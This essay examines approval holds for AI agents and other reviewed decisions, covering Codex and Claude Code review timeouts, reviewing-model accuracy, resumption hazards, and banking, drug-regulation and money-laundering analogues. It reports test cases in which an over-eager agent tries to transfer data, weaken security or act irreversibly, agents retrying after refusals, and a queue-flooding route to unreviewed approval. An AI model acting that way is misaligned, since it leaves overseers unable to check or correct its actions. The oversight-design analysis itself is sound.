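4. **Wait.** The simplest method is to leave the agent's program running until the answer comes, but this is fragile. One AWS service ends a session after 15 minutes if the wait stops the program from answering routine health checks. Temporal's software can wait indefinitely without using any computing power. In Pydantic's *Deferred Tools*, part of a toolkit for building agents, the run simply ends at the request, and a new run starts once the approvals are ready.
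5. **Resume or cancel.** If the reviewer approves, the agent has to get back to where it was. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, from another cloud company, describes one method. The software runs the agent's code again from the beginning but takes the results of completed steps from a log instead of repeating them. When it reaches the approved action, it carries that out and continues.

### How often the answer is yes

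*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI gave Codex users the option of sending most approval requests to a second AI agent. The paper illustrates its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Codex carried out 9,280 of them in a sandbox, a restricted area from which it can't reach the network or change files outside the project. The other 720 needed review, and the second agent approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

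Without the reviewing agent, a person would have had to handle all 720 requests. If each took a minute to notice and answer, Codex would have spent 12 hours waiting. The reviewing agent leaves only three requests for a person, so even if each took an hour, Codex would wait three hours in total.

The 99% approval rate measures the reviewing agent's decisions, not people's. The agent also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, so it seldom blocks what people would allow. But the sample does not measure how often people refuse requests, and there seem to be no good public figures for that or for how long people take to answer a coding agent. The missing data on response times matters more here, because the choice of default depends on the length of the wait. Companies could easily collect this data by recording when each request appears and when the answer arrives.

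The reviewing agent also misses things. In tests on artificial cases, it refused 90.3% of an over-eager agent's attempts to transfer data it shouldn't, weaken security or do something irreversible. AWS warns developers not to rely on a language model to judge risk if it reads the same untrusted content as the request, and recommends fixed rules as the final authority. Anthropic deals with this partly by withholding the contents of files and web pages from the model that reviews Claude Code's actions. An automatic reviewer works well for hundreds of routine requests, but much less well for a request to delete the only copy of something.

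### When nobody answers

As of November 2026, Claude Code normally starts in auto mode, in which a second model reviews most risky actions. Commands to delete critical folders, such as the user's home folder, are an exception. In a terminal, these commands trigger a prompt to the user with a two-minute countdown. If the user presses any key, the countdown stops and the prompt stays open. If time runs out, Claude Code blocks the deletion, tells the agent what to do instead and lets it continue. After three unanswered prompts, it blocks such deletions immediately until the user sends a new message. This is sensible because three unanswered prompts suggest that nobody is there, and a fourth would waste another two minutes.

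Other systems allow anything from no time at all to a week.

| System | Time allowed | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, deletion of a critical folder in auto mode | 2 minutes | Refuses the deletion and continues the task |
| Claude Code, command that the user wants to be asked about | No limit | Waits |
| Claude Code, unattended run in its manual mode | None | Refuses anything that needs approval |
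| Temporal's sample program | 5 minutes | Ends the task without acting |
| Cloudflare's sample program | 7 days | Ends the task, after a reminder at 4 hours and a message to a manager at 24 |
| AWS's advice | The developer decides | Asks a second reviewer, then usually blocks the action |

Both leading coding agents also treat no decision from an automatic reviewer as a refusal. Codex does not run the action if its reviewing agent times out, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Claude Code does the same if its reviewing model returns no verdict.

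The time limits differ so much partly because they suit different reviewers. Two minutes is reasonable for a programmer at the keyboard but far too short for a manager who has to approve an expense claim. A two-minute limit doesn't help a programmer who has gone to lunch, but it does keep the agent from waiting long for a reply.

Asking a second person helps if the two are unlikely to be away at the same time. If each independently answers within a day 90% of the time, only 1% of requests go unanswered after a day. If both work in the same office and the request arrives on Friday evening, asking the second person barely helps.

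An agent waiting for approval without a time limit can stall forever if the reviewer is unavailable. AWS therefore treats the missing limit as a design mistake, which is a little too strong, because some tasks can wait. Pausing such a task does no harm beyond the delay if it uses no computing power and blocks nobody else. The main danger is that everyone forgets about it, which a reminder would prevent.

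### Should silence count as refusal?

An approval request that times out should count as refused, because the person has not judged the action. If an agent could go ahead once the time ran out, its riskiest steps would tend to go unchecked at night and at weekends, when nobody is around to notice the damage either. Refusal is also usually easier to correct. An owner can approve a refused deletion the next morning, having lost one night, but may have no way to recover the records of 3,000 real customers once the agent has deleted them.

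But refusal can do damage too. Suppose the agent is moving the shop's website to a new server and needs approval for the last step after it has already switched off the old server. A refusal at 2 a.m. leaves the shop offline until someone wakes up, much as the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco blocked the road while they waited. A longer time limit would not help, and the agent should have asked before it switched off the old server. If part of a task is dangerous to leave half done, the agent needs approval for that whole part before starting it.

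An agent may also respond to a refusal by trying something else. This worked in four of the seven cases that Trębacz and colleagues report, but in those cases the reviewing agent had given a reason. When a request expires, the agent doesn't learn whether anything was wrong with its plan, so its next idea may be no better. OpenAI stops the run after repeated refusals. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after its reviewing model has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total, but in an unattended run there is usually nobody to ask, so the agent keeps working. OpenAI's rule seems safer for unattended runs, since an agent that is refused repeatedly has probably misunderstood what it is allowed to do.

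Refusing by default does not always do less damage than approving by default. If only 1% of flagged actions are harmful, refusing does less damage overall only when a harmful action does more than 99 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one. A request to read a public web page will often not meet that threshold. In such cases it is better for the agent to act without asking, since a request that counts as approved when no one answers mostly just interrupts people. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users give the agent far wider permissions than it needs, so asking too often can lead to less checking.

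Treating silence as consent makes sense only for a notice with a deadline, such as a message that the newsletter will go out at noon unless the owner objects. Even then, it works only if the software has confirmation that the owner has seen the notice, and only for actions that would do little harm if the owner forgot to reply.

If the owner doesn't reply to a request for approval, the agent should not take any action that can't be undone, but it should not treat the silence as a final refusal either. For example, if the owner refuses a deletion, the agent should drop the idea for the rest of the task, but if the owner was out, it should be free to ask again later. Software that records both cases as "denied" loses this distinction.

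### Working on something else in the meantime

While an agent waits for approval of one step, it can often work on others. Suppose the shop's task has twelve steps that take an hour each. Step 5 is the deletion, which the owner takes six hours to review. The agent can design the newsletter in steps 6 to 9 during the review, because that work doesn't depend on the deletion. In steps 10 to 12 it builds and tests the mailing list, which depends on the deletion.

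| Rule | What the agent does during the six-hour review | Hours until the task is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Stop everything | Nothing | 18 |
| Continue the independent steps | Steps 6 to 9, then nothing for two hours | 14 |
| Proceed with the deletion | Steps 5 to 10 | 12, with the risk of deleting real customers |

An agent that stops all work during a review of R hours is delayed by R hours. If it has four hours of work that doesn't depend on the review and does that work while it waits, the delay is only R − 4 hours, or zero if R is four or less.

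The best default depends on whether the agent can do other work during a hold. Suppose an agent is waiting for approval of a deletion that has a 1% chance of being wrong, and each hour of delay costs the owner £20. If the agent stops everything, the hold costs about £119 on average, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong deletion would do more than about £12,000 of damage. If the agent continues with steps that don't depend on the deletion, the hold costs about £40, and the threshold falls to about £4,000. Many actions that seem too minor to justify a hold would justify one if the agent had other work to do.

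If the owner refuses the deletion, the four hours spent on the newsletter are probably still useful. They might not be if step 5 determined whether the shop would have a newsletter. In that case, the agent should start with work that would be needed whether the owner approves or refuses.

The agent could also request approval at the start. The answer would arrive after six hours. By then the agent would have finished steps 1 to 4, 6 and 7, and it could complete the whole task in 12 hours without taking any risk. This requires the agent to plan its changes in advance. In Claude Code's plan mode, for example, the agent studies the project and proposes changes, and makes no edits until the user approves the plan. But the shop's agent may not be able to identify the 3,000 records to delete until it has finished step 4, and general approval for "removing duplicates" is of little use.

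*Right to History* describes software that lets an agent keep working while one of its actions is held for approval. The agent's authorisation stays active, and the agent may submit any other action that does not itself need approval. The software checks permissions and budget, but the agent has to work out which steps depend on the pending decision.

An agent can have trouble telling which steps are independent of the action awaiting approval. If a shop's agent is waiting to delete customer records, a newsletter article that says how many customers the shop has depends on that deletion. The agent might also change the records the owner is reviewing, so that the owner approves something that no longer exists. A cautious rule would let the agent continue only with steps that neither read nor write the data involved in the held action. Software can enforce this rule by recording which data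 each step uses, without relying on the agent's judgement.

Part of the held action may also be able to go ahead. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six responses besides allowing and denying: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. Narrowing and modifying produce partial actions. If 2,400 of the 3,000 records are exact duplicates of other records, the owner could set a rule that lets the agent delete those, then review only the other 600.

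### What can go wrong on resuming

**The situation has changed.** During the six-hour review, a customer places an order under one of the supposed duplicate records. The owner's approval was reasonable for the records as they were before the order, but deleting them now would destroy a live order.

One remedy is to tie the approval to the circumstances in which the person gave it. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes software that issues each approval for one exact action, under one version of the rules and one recorded state of the system. The approval also expires. If the state has changed or someone has tightened the rules by the time the agent acts, the software denies the action.

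The designer has to decide what counts as the state. If it includes the shop's whole database, every sale cancels the approval, and an approval that arrives six hours later would never be valid. If it includes only the 3,000 records and their orders, one new order blocks the entire deletion. It would be better for the agent to treat each record separately, delete the 2,999 that have not changed, and ask again about the other one.

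The software should also check the rules again after approval. In *Right to History*, an approved action goes back through all the ordinary checks except the one that would trigger a second hold. According to the *Claude Code Changelog*, an unattended session paused at an action can apply the relevant rule again when it resumes. The software can therefore refuse an action that a person has approved. When it does, it should tell that person, who will otherwise assume that the agent has done the work.

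In a long task, the hold can get lost. A user can tell Claude Code in conversation to wait for a review before publishing anything. Its reviewing model then blocks publication until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides the review is finished. But the model finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. If it drops the message that contained the restriction, the hold disappears. Anthropic advises users who need certainty to write a permanent rule instead. A hold meant to last for hours should be stored outside the conversation.

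**The action happens twice.** An agent may pay a supplier twice if two managers both press "approve". It may also do so if its computer crashes after it makes the payment but before it records it, because the agent then resumes from its last saved state and pays again. This is a problem for payments but not for actions that can be repeated harmlessly, such as deleting a record.

Faramesh guards against duplicate requests by keeping one record for each action. The first request changes the record from new to pending in a single step that nothing can interrupt. Because the record is then pending, any other request for the same action waits for the same result. Fatmi sent a million duplicates of one request through 64 parallel processes, and the action never ran twice.

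That test ran on one computer. The problem is harder with two, because if the connection fails after the agent sends a payment order but before the bank replies, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through. Usually, the agent puts a unique number on the order, and the bank ignores any later order with the same number. Pydantic recommends something similar for the approval request, so that a retry does not create a second message or database entry. Recognising duplicates by content alone would be a mistake, because the shop may want to send the same person £20 twice.

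**Records or money stay locked.** If the agent prevents the first problem by locking the 3,000 records against changes during the review, none of those customers can place an order for six hours, or perhaps for much longer if the agent crashes. Similarly, if the agent reserves £500 for an advertisement and nobody ever answers the approval request, the shop can't spend that money on anything else.

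In *Right to History*, each agent has a budget for its actions, and an action waiting for approval reserves part of it. If the reviewer refuses or the request expires, the software returns 80% of the reserved amount. In one test, an agent with a budget of 1,000 units reserved 15 for an action and had 997 after the refusal. The deduction is meant to stop an agent from tying up its budget with endless requests. But if the operator has set no time limit, the amount reserved for an unanswered request could stay locked indefinitely.

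Every lock and reservation should therefore have its own expiry time, which takes effect even if the agent has crashed. The expiry time also has to be long enough to cover the expected review. If the shop's advertising slot is reserved for one hour and the owner takes six hours to respond, the reservation will have expired before the owner approves the booking. The agent should then check the new price and ask again if it is higher.

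### Acting in a form that can be undone

An agent can avoid many of these problems if it can act first and undo the action later. In 2024 Shishir Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed GoEX, a system that lets an action take effect and gives the person a way to undo it. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action by its result than by the code that would produce it. When an action can't be undone, GoEX tries to limit the possible damage by restricting what the agent can access.

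Current coding agents use a version of this idea, because programmers usually keep their files under version control, which stores earlier versions. When Codex starts in a folder with version control, it recommends letting the agent edit files freely. Otherwise, it recommends read-only access. Claude Code has a mode that lets the agent edit files without asking, and the user reviews the changes afterwards. In auto mode, its reviewing model also stops the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, but the agent may cancel jobs it started itself. Treating existing files more cautiously than the agent's own work is a good rule of thumb for other agents too, since the user can usually do without something the agent made recently.

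Another method is staging, in which the agent prepares the change somewhere it has no effect yet. In OpenAI's example of automatically repairing faulty code, Codex can read the shared code but not change it, and the software saves its edits as a list of changes. A separate program with permission to change the code then turns the list into a proposal for the programmers to review, and if they reject it, there is nothing to undo.

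Staging would also help with the shop's twelve steps. The agent could copy the customer database, delete the 3,000 records from the copy, and use the copy to build the mailing list. It would finish in 12 hours, plus the time to apply the changes to the real database. If the owner refused the deletion after the six-hour review, the agent would lose the two hours it had spent on steps 5 and 10. With a 1% chance of refusal, the expected loss is about a minute, while waiting to start the dependent steps would certainly lose two hours.

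While the agent works on a copy, customers keep changing their details in the original, so the software has to combine two sets of changes at the end. The copy also contains the same personal data as the original and needs the same protection. A simpler solution is to hide the duplicates at first and delete them a month later. Even then, undoing gets harder with time. If staff have spent three weeks adding notes to the remaining record of each pair, restoring the hidden one won't separate the notes.

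Emails are harder to undo because the recipient may already have read them. An agent can save the message as a draft or put it in an outbox that sends it after an hour, but once it has been sent, the only remedy is a correction. If a shop's newsletter goes to 20,000 people with the wrong price, the shop may have to honour that price. The agent could limit the damage by sending the newsletter to 200 people first, but it couldn't undo the mistake for those 200.

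Payments fall somewhere between files and emails in how easily they can be reversed. A shop can cancel a card payment that it has authorised but not captured, but it can't cancel a bank transfer once the bank has sent it. An honest supplier will probably return a mistaken payment, though not necessarily before the shop needs the money. An agent can safely prepare a transfer overnight, but it should not send it until someone has approved it.

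## Time limits and who pays for delay

Both leading coding agents treat a missing decision as a refusal, while Singapore's banks send a held payment if the customer does nothing. Under either rule, the wait ends without anyone judging the case. An organisation that sets a time limit has to choose what happens when it expires, and that choice also changes how hard people try to decide in time.

### Four ways for a case to expire

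| Expiry rule | What happens to an undecided case | When it works well |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse into approval | The action takes effect | Most flags are wrong, or someone can still undo the harm |
| Lapse into refusal | The action does not take effect | The harm would be severe, and people can ask again |
| Return to the first automated judgment | The software's original decision takes effect | That decision is usually right |
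| Pass to someone else | The wait continues with a new reviewer | The new reviewer has time to spare |

The best expiry rule can differ from the best interim default, because an expired case has no review left to wait for. In the earlier example of a £2,000 payment with a 20% chance of fraud, the bank should hold the payment during a short review. If the time limit passes without a decision, the bank should send the payment, because sending it has an average cost of £280 and cancelling it has an average cost of £320.

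That calculation assumes that unread cases are as risky as the rest, but their risk depends on how reviewers choose what to read. Suppose five of 100 requests are harmful and reviewers have time to read 40. If they read in order of arrival, about 5% of the unread requests are harmful. If they start with the most suspicious and find four of the five harmful requests, only one of the 60 unread requests (1.7%) is harmful, so automatically approving unread requests when time runs out is much safer.

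When a review runs out of time, following the software's first judgment can be the least bad option, even though the system flagged the case for a person to check. Suppose software wants to remove 60 posts and keep 40, and is right 70% of the time in each group. Following it produces 30 mistakes, while keeping all 100 posts would produce 54 and removing them all would produce 46. Following the software works much worse if reviewers usually overturn it, as they did in the Meta queue that removed content when the time limit expired.

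Passing a case to another reviewer only postpones the choice, because that reviewer may not answer either. The system still needs one of the other three rules for when the last reviewer in the chain doesn't answer.

### When the backlog outlasts the limit

A time limit that rarely takes effect in a quiet month can determine the outcome of most cases in a busy one. The table shows the share of cases that expire before a reviewer starts on them. It uses the simple queue model from earlier, with a 24-hour limit and a team that can review 100 cases a day in order of arrival.

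| Arrivals a day | Expired cases stay in the queue | Software removes expired cases |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.6% | less than 0.1% |
| 99 | 36% | 0.6% |
| 105 | all of them, after about three weeks | 5% |
| 200 | all of them, after about a day | 50% |

If 105 cases arrive each day and reviewers can handle 100, the backlog grows by five cases a day and reaches a full day's work after about 20 days. If expired cases stay in the queue, reviewers then spend all their time on cases that the rule has already settled, and their work changes nothing unless they can reverse the outcome.

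Removing expired cases lets the team decide 100 of every 105. This is clearly better if the outcome is final once a case expires. But if an expired case is approved by default and a reviewer could still reverse the approval, removing the case also removes the last chance to catch a mistake.

Removal doesn't help much with a sudden surge. If HMRC had set a four-week limit when its Child Benefit backlog stood at 22,000 cases, and staff had closed 1,000 a week, they would have decided 4,000 within the limit. The expiry rule would have settled the other 18,000, or 82%.

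### Silence as consent in British money-laundering law

A British bank that suspects a customer's money comes from crime may commit an offence by moving it. The bank can protect itself by asking the National Crime Agency for consent, known as requesting a DAML (defence against money laundering). It must then hold the transaction, but it can go ahead if the agency doesn't refuse within a set period, as Money Laundering Bulletin's *Consent requests* explains.

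That period is seven working days, starting on the first working day after the request. If no refusal comes in that time, the bank may go ahead. A refusal starts a 31-day freeze, during which investigators can ask a court to freeze or seize the money. If they get no order, the bank may go ahead when the freeze ends. A court can extend the freeze by up to 186 days in total.

Banks and other firms made 57,666 of these requests in the year to March 2025, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). The authorities obtained 2,048 orders to freeze or take assets, worth a record £382.6 million. The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* reports that more than £103 million of that came from a single request.

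The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* breaks down decisions for the year before. Of 57,081 requests, the agency expressly granted 10,419 (18%) and refused 2,881 (5%). Those figures don't show how many of the other 43,781 received consent by default when the time limit passed. The agency grants only requests that meet the full criteria, so it may have closed some of the rest as invalid.

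The agency's average turnaround was 3.11 days that year and 2.8 days the next, well within the limit. This suggests that it doesn't usually leave decisions until the last moment. But the average covers "decisions", which may not include requests the agency did not answer.

Refusals that the agency later reversed rose from 72 in 2022-23 to 906 in 2023-24, when they made up 31% of all refusals. The agency attributes the rise mainly to investigators using the 31-day freeze to look into a case for longer than the first period allowed. When a short limit ends in automatic approval, a reviewer who is still unsure has a reason to refuse, and the customer may then wait a month instead of a week.

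Treating the agency's silence as approval is still defensible here. Fewer than four orders followed for every 100 requests, so freezing money until the agency gave express permission would delay many customers whose money nobody ever takes. The agency also sorts requests before deciding which to pursue, so those it doesn't pursue are probably safer than average. The authorities can still recover money after the agency consents. Of the £240.1 million they denied to suspected criminals in 2023-24, £49.7 million came from requests the agency had granted. Nobody has published how much criminal money moved after the agency stayed silent, a figure that would settle the matter.

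The government has also reduced the number of requests by raising the value below which banks and payment firms can handle criminal property without asking. This threshold rose from £250 to £1,000 in January 2023 and to £3,000 in July 2025. After the first change, requests fell by 23% and refusals rose by 44%. The agency attributes the extra refusals to better reports and better targeting, and sees no marked effect on the value of assets denied. For small transactions, a higher threshold is better for customers than an expiry rule because they don't have to wait a week for the same result.

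### What deadlines do to the quality of review

Reviewers may decide badly if they have a deadline. The best-known evidence comes from the U.S. Food and Drug Administration, which reviews new drugs before companies may sell them.

In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees in return for faster reviews. The agency had to finish 90% of its reviews on time, within six months for important new drugs and twelve months, later cut to ten, for the rest. If it was late, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid its staff, but the drug was not automatically approved.

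Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Before the six-month deadline, few approvals came in the sixth month. After it was introduced, an important drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had dropped almost twelvefold.

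They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, for the years 1993 to 2007. The deadline group had 3.3 times the odds of later needing a new warning of the most serious kind and 6.9 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons. Data from the agency's advisory committees suggested that this happens because deadlines do the most harm to the last stage of a review, when the agency works out what the label should say and how doctors should manage the risks.

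One objection is that difficult drugs are more likely both to reach the deadline, because they take longer to review, and to cause trouble afterwards. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience, but that may not be enough. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the analysis left out obvious confounding factors and that the data contained clear errors. After correcting the data and making further adjustments, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

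An earlier version of the research, published in 2008, had similar problems. After the agency pointed out mistakes, Carpenter corrected them but said that the agency's own records had errors too. According to the revised figures in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems. That is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result substantially.

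Cohen, Gurun and Li's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021) avoids some of this dispute by studying a different kind of deadline. Almost 19% of the drug approvals it examined in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays, although no law required it. Drugs approved in these rushes were linked to more hospitalisations and deaths.

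The December drugs did not seem harder to review, and the December rush was larger in years when regulators had approved few drugs earlier in the year. Cohen and colleagues conclude that regulators were hurrying to finish pending reviews before the year ended. They suggest that regulators lean towards approval because people notice how many drugs they approve, while side effects may take years to appear. They could not tell whether the hurry did harm overall, because they did not measure how much patients gained from the drugs.

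There is good evidence that deadlines cause decisions to bunch. The claim that bunching makes the decisions worse is plausible but disputed, and the evidence comes from reviews that last months, so the same odds may not apply to a moderator with 30 seconds per post. Deadlines also have benefits that safety figures leave out. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Some patients may be too sick to wait the extra 14 months.

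Cohen and colleagues propose that regulators spread approvals more evenly, or put some of those made in busy periods in a "holding tank" for a second look before they take effect. A bank could also take a second look at payments that its staff release in the last hour before a time limit, if a short extra hold does little harm. Otherwise, the hold would add to the delay that the limit was supposed to prevent.

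### Who bears the cost of waiting

An organisation that pays for reviewers but not for delay will tend to hire too few reviewers. The queue model can show how large this effect might be. Suppose a bank holds 80 payments a day for review, each day on hold costs the payer £15, and the capacity to do one more review a day costs the bank £20 a day. The cheapest amount of spare capacity for the bank is

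√(cost of a day's delay to the bank × arrivals per day ÷ cost of one more review a day)

If the bank had to bear the full £15, it would pay for about 7.7 more reviews a day than it needs on average, and a typical payment would wait about three hours. If it bears only 1% of that cost, because a few customers complain or leave, it pays for about 0.8 more, and the typical wait is 31 hours. The bank saves about £140 a day in staff costs, and its customers lose about £1,400. If the bank bears none of the cost, it has no financial reason to keep spare capacity, and holds can last indefinitely.

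This conclusion is deduced from a model, and real organisations also care about their reputation, legal duties and customers. But several earlier cases fit it. Bank of America froze benefit accounts with no planned end, and the people who went without money could not move their benefits to another bank. Proceeding during a review can also drag on for the same reason. Meta left listed users' posts up for as long as 222 days while other people suffered the harm from those posts.

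An expiry rule can give the reviewing organisation a reason to hurry if silence leads to an outcome it wants to avoid. The National Crime Agency loses little when an innocent customer waits, yet it answers within three days on average. Part of the reason may be that money it suspects is criminal will move if it doesn't answer. If silence meant refusal, the agency could leave requests unanswered and the money would stay where it was.

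HMRC's revised process for Child Benefit has a similar effect. Payments now continue while the parent answers, so a slow enquiry into an ineligible claim costs HMRC money. Under the old rule, the family bore the cost of delay.

### Provisional credit under Regulation E

Regulation E, the US rule covering debit cards and most other electronic transfers from consumer accounts, moves the cost of waiting to the bank without deciding who is right in the dispute.

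1. A customer tells the bank about an error, such as a $300 withdrawal that she did not make.
2. The bank has 10 business days to investigate and decide.
3. If it needs longer, it can take up to 45 days from the date of her report, but it must normally credit the disputed money to her account within the first 10 business days. She can spend it during the investigation. If the bank has good reason to think that the withdrawal was unauthorised, it may keep back up to $50.
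4. If the bank finds an error, it has one business day to correct it. If it finds none, it must explain why and may take the credit back. For five business days after telling her, it must honour her cheques and regular payments, without overdraft fees, if the credit would have covered them.

The limits are longer for new accounts, and the bank can take up to 90 days to investigate foreign transfers and purchases in shops. It also doesn't have to give the credit if it asks the customer to confirm her report in writing and she doesn't do so within 10 business days.

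When the time limit expires, the rule changes the default from withholding the money to paying it, but leaves the final decision open. This protects a customer who needs the $300 for rent much better than a refund six weeks later would. It also protects the bank better than settling the dispute in her favour after 10 days would.

At 5% annual interest, the bank loses only about $1.40 by crediting a customer $300 for 35 days. The bigger risk is that she made a false report and has spent the money by the time the bank finds out. If 20% of reports are false and the bank recovers half the money credited on those, it loses an average of $30 per $300 credit.

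The bank can avoid that loss by deciding before the tenth business day, so the rule gives it a strong incentive to do so. The incentive is much weaker afterwards, but this matters less because an honest customer already has the money. However, a bank may meet the deadline by rejecting reports it has not properly investigated. Bank of America's filter rejected reports this way immediately, and a bank owes no provisional credit on a report it has already rejected. The credit requirement therefore works only if someone also checks that the bank properly investigates reports before rejecting them.

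Other organisations could copy the idea where money can replace whatever is on hold. A marketplace could advance a seller part of a payment under review, and a tax authority could release part of a frozen refund. The idea works less well for a held post about tonight's match, because nobody can give the author back the audience lost during the review.

### How people respond to a known rule

Some people will exploit a predictable delay. Provisional credit, for example, gives criminals another reason to file false reports of theft, because they can withdraw the credit before the bank decides. If a system approves any request that isn't reviewed in time, someone could fill the queue with hundreds of harmless requests so that a harmful one is approved without review. This second risk is an inference from how queues work, and there seems to be no documented case of it in the systems described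 here.

People don't always exploit such openings. Cohen and colleagues checked whether drug companies timed their applications to benefit from the December rush, which would have produced a surge of ordinary applications in February and priority ones in June. They found no evidence of this in the American data.

Reviewers can shorten a queue by deciding cases without reading them. The studies of drug approvals, and the research on patent examiners that Naito cites, show at most that people under pressure become more lenient and perhaps more careless. More direct evidence comes from American health insurance, where the pressure was to reject rather than approve. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after software marked them as not meeting its rules, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about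 100 hours in total, whereas reading each claim for one minute would have taken about 5,000. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete.

Drug regulators get credit for approvals, and they approved drugs when they were hurried. Doctors at an insurer, which saves money by rejecting claims, rejected claims without reading them. To predict how overwhelmed reviewers will decide, a designer should therefore ask which answer is easier for them to defend or cheaper for their employer. A user who is tired of an AI agent's prompts will probably approve them, because approval gets the task finished. No public figures show how often users approve without reading.

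Managers can also let cases expire. If 105 cases arrive each day for a team that can handle 100, and the software removes each case after 24 hours, the backlog settles at about 100. Anyone who looks only at the backlog will think the team is keeping up, although five people a day get no review. Meta has said it would explore letting cases in its main queue lapse when volumes rise suddenly, but it is harder to establish whether managers set time limits to make a backlog look better.

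Managers have hidden waiting lists in other ways. In 2014 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs examined the department's Phoenix hospital system, where waiting times counted towards managers' pay awards. Phoenix had reported that new patients waited 24 days on average for a first primary care appointment. In a sample of 226 patients, the true average was 115 days. About 1,700 veterans waiting for care were not on the official list.

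An organisation can remove much of this temptation by counting expired cases against the team just as it counts late ones. It should also tell the person affected that time ran out before anyone looked at the case. For example, a bank should tell a payer "we did not get to this in time" rather than "declined", so that the payer knows to ask again and doesn't assume the bank found something wrong.

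## Measuring whether the interim default works

An organisation can't tell from its count of expired cases whether it chose the right interim default, even if the count is accurate. The choice between holding and proceeding depends on the chance that a flag is right. If a bank lets a flagged payment through and it was fraudulent, the victim will probably report it, but if the bank cancels the payment, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent. A bank that cancels every flagged payment therefore can't learn its false-alarm rate, however many payments it handles.

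The selective labels problem arises when a decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases them. Judges don't release people at random, so the record of those they released is a poor guide to those they kept in jail. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud model that researchers at eBay trained on data with outcomes for about 2.06 million approved payments but none for 3.91 million blocked ones.

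Holding payments for review only partly reveals whether the software was right to flag them. If the reviewer releases a payment, the bank will eventually see whether anyone reports it as fraud. But if the reviewer wrongly cancels a legitimate payment, the bank records it as fraud caught. The overturn rate therefore measures how often reviewers disagree with the software, which can differ from how often the software is wrong.

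### Releasing a few cases at random

The remedy is to let a small random share of flagged cases through and see what happens. Suppose a bank flags 10,000 payments and sends 500 of them, chosen at random, without further checks. If 100 turn out to be fraudulent, the bank's estimate of p is 20%. The usual 95% margin of error for a sample of that size is 3.5 percentage points either way:

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500) ≈ 0.035

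If each fraud loses £1,400, the 100 frauds in the sample cost £140,000. The 400 honest payers avoid a hold, which saves them £18,000 in total if a review takes three days and each day costs a payer £15. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many releases and raise the fraud losses to £560,000.

The bank may not need such a precise estimate. If it released only 50 payments and found ten frauds, p would probably be between 10% and 34%. That whole range is far above the 3.1% cut-off for a three-day hold on a £2,000 payment, and the test would cost only £14,000. The bank should therefore start with a small batch and release more only if the result is still unclear.

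In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about fraud detection at Stripe, Manapat recommends releasing fewer of the payments that look most suspicious. The bank must then weight each released payment by one divided by its chance of release, so a payment with a 5% chance counts as 20 payments.

| | Moderately suspicious | Very suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged payments | 8,000 | 2,000 |
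| Chance of release | 5% | 1% |
| Released | 400 | 20 |
| Found to be fraudulent | 40 | 12 |
| Weight of each | 20 | 100 |
| Estimated frauds in the group | 800 | 1,200 |

The weighted total is 2,000 frauds in 10,000 payments, so p is again 20%. Without the weights, the bank would count 52 frauds in 420 payments and put p at 12%.

This version loses £72,800 instead of £140,000, but the margin of error grows to about five points, mainly because each very suspicious payment released counts as 100. Releasing 260 payments at random from the whole 10,000 would have cost the same and been about as precise. Releasing fewer of the very suspicious payments is more useful when the bank wants to learn about borderline ones, such as when deciding where its software should start flagging. Stripe's own estimates fluctuated at first. A payment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of release counts as 10,000 payments,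 so one such payment can change the estimate a lot.

The bank should also make one random choice per customer session rather than per payment. If it releases 5% of payments at random, a thief who tries a stolen card ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one payment through. The ten attempts are also not independent pieces of evidence, which is Manapat's reason for releasing or blocking the whole session.

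The results arrive late because cardholders can take weeks to notice a fraud. Manapat describes waiting about 60 days before using the data. An estimate of p therefore describes flags from about two months ago, and a new scam could have changed p since then.

A bank that lets flagged payments proceed during review sees the frauds but not how much trouble a hold would cause honest payers. It can find out by holding a small random share of flagged payments and recording missed bills and lost sales.

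### Where random release is unacceptable

Random release is easiest to defend when money can make up for the harm and the organisation pays the compensation. To test a default, a platform should not publish an intimate image, a hospital should not release a drug order that could kill the patient, and an agent should not delete a company's only copy of its records. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that high stakes make careful evaluation more important but also harder.

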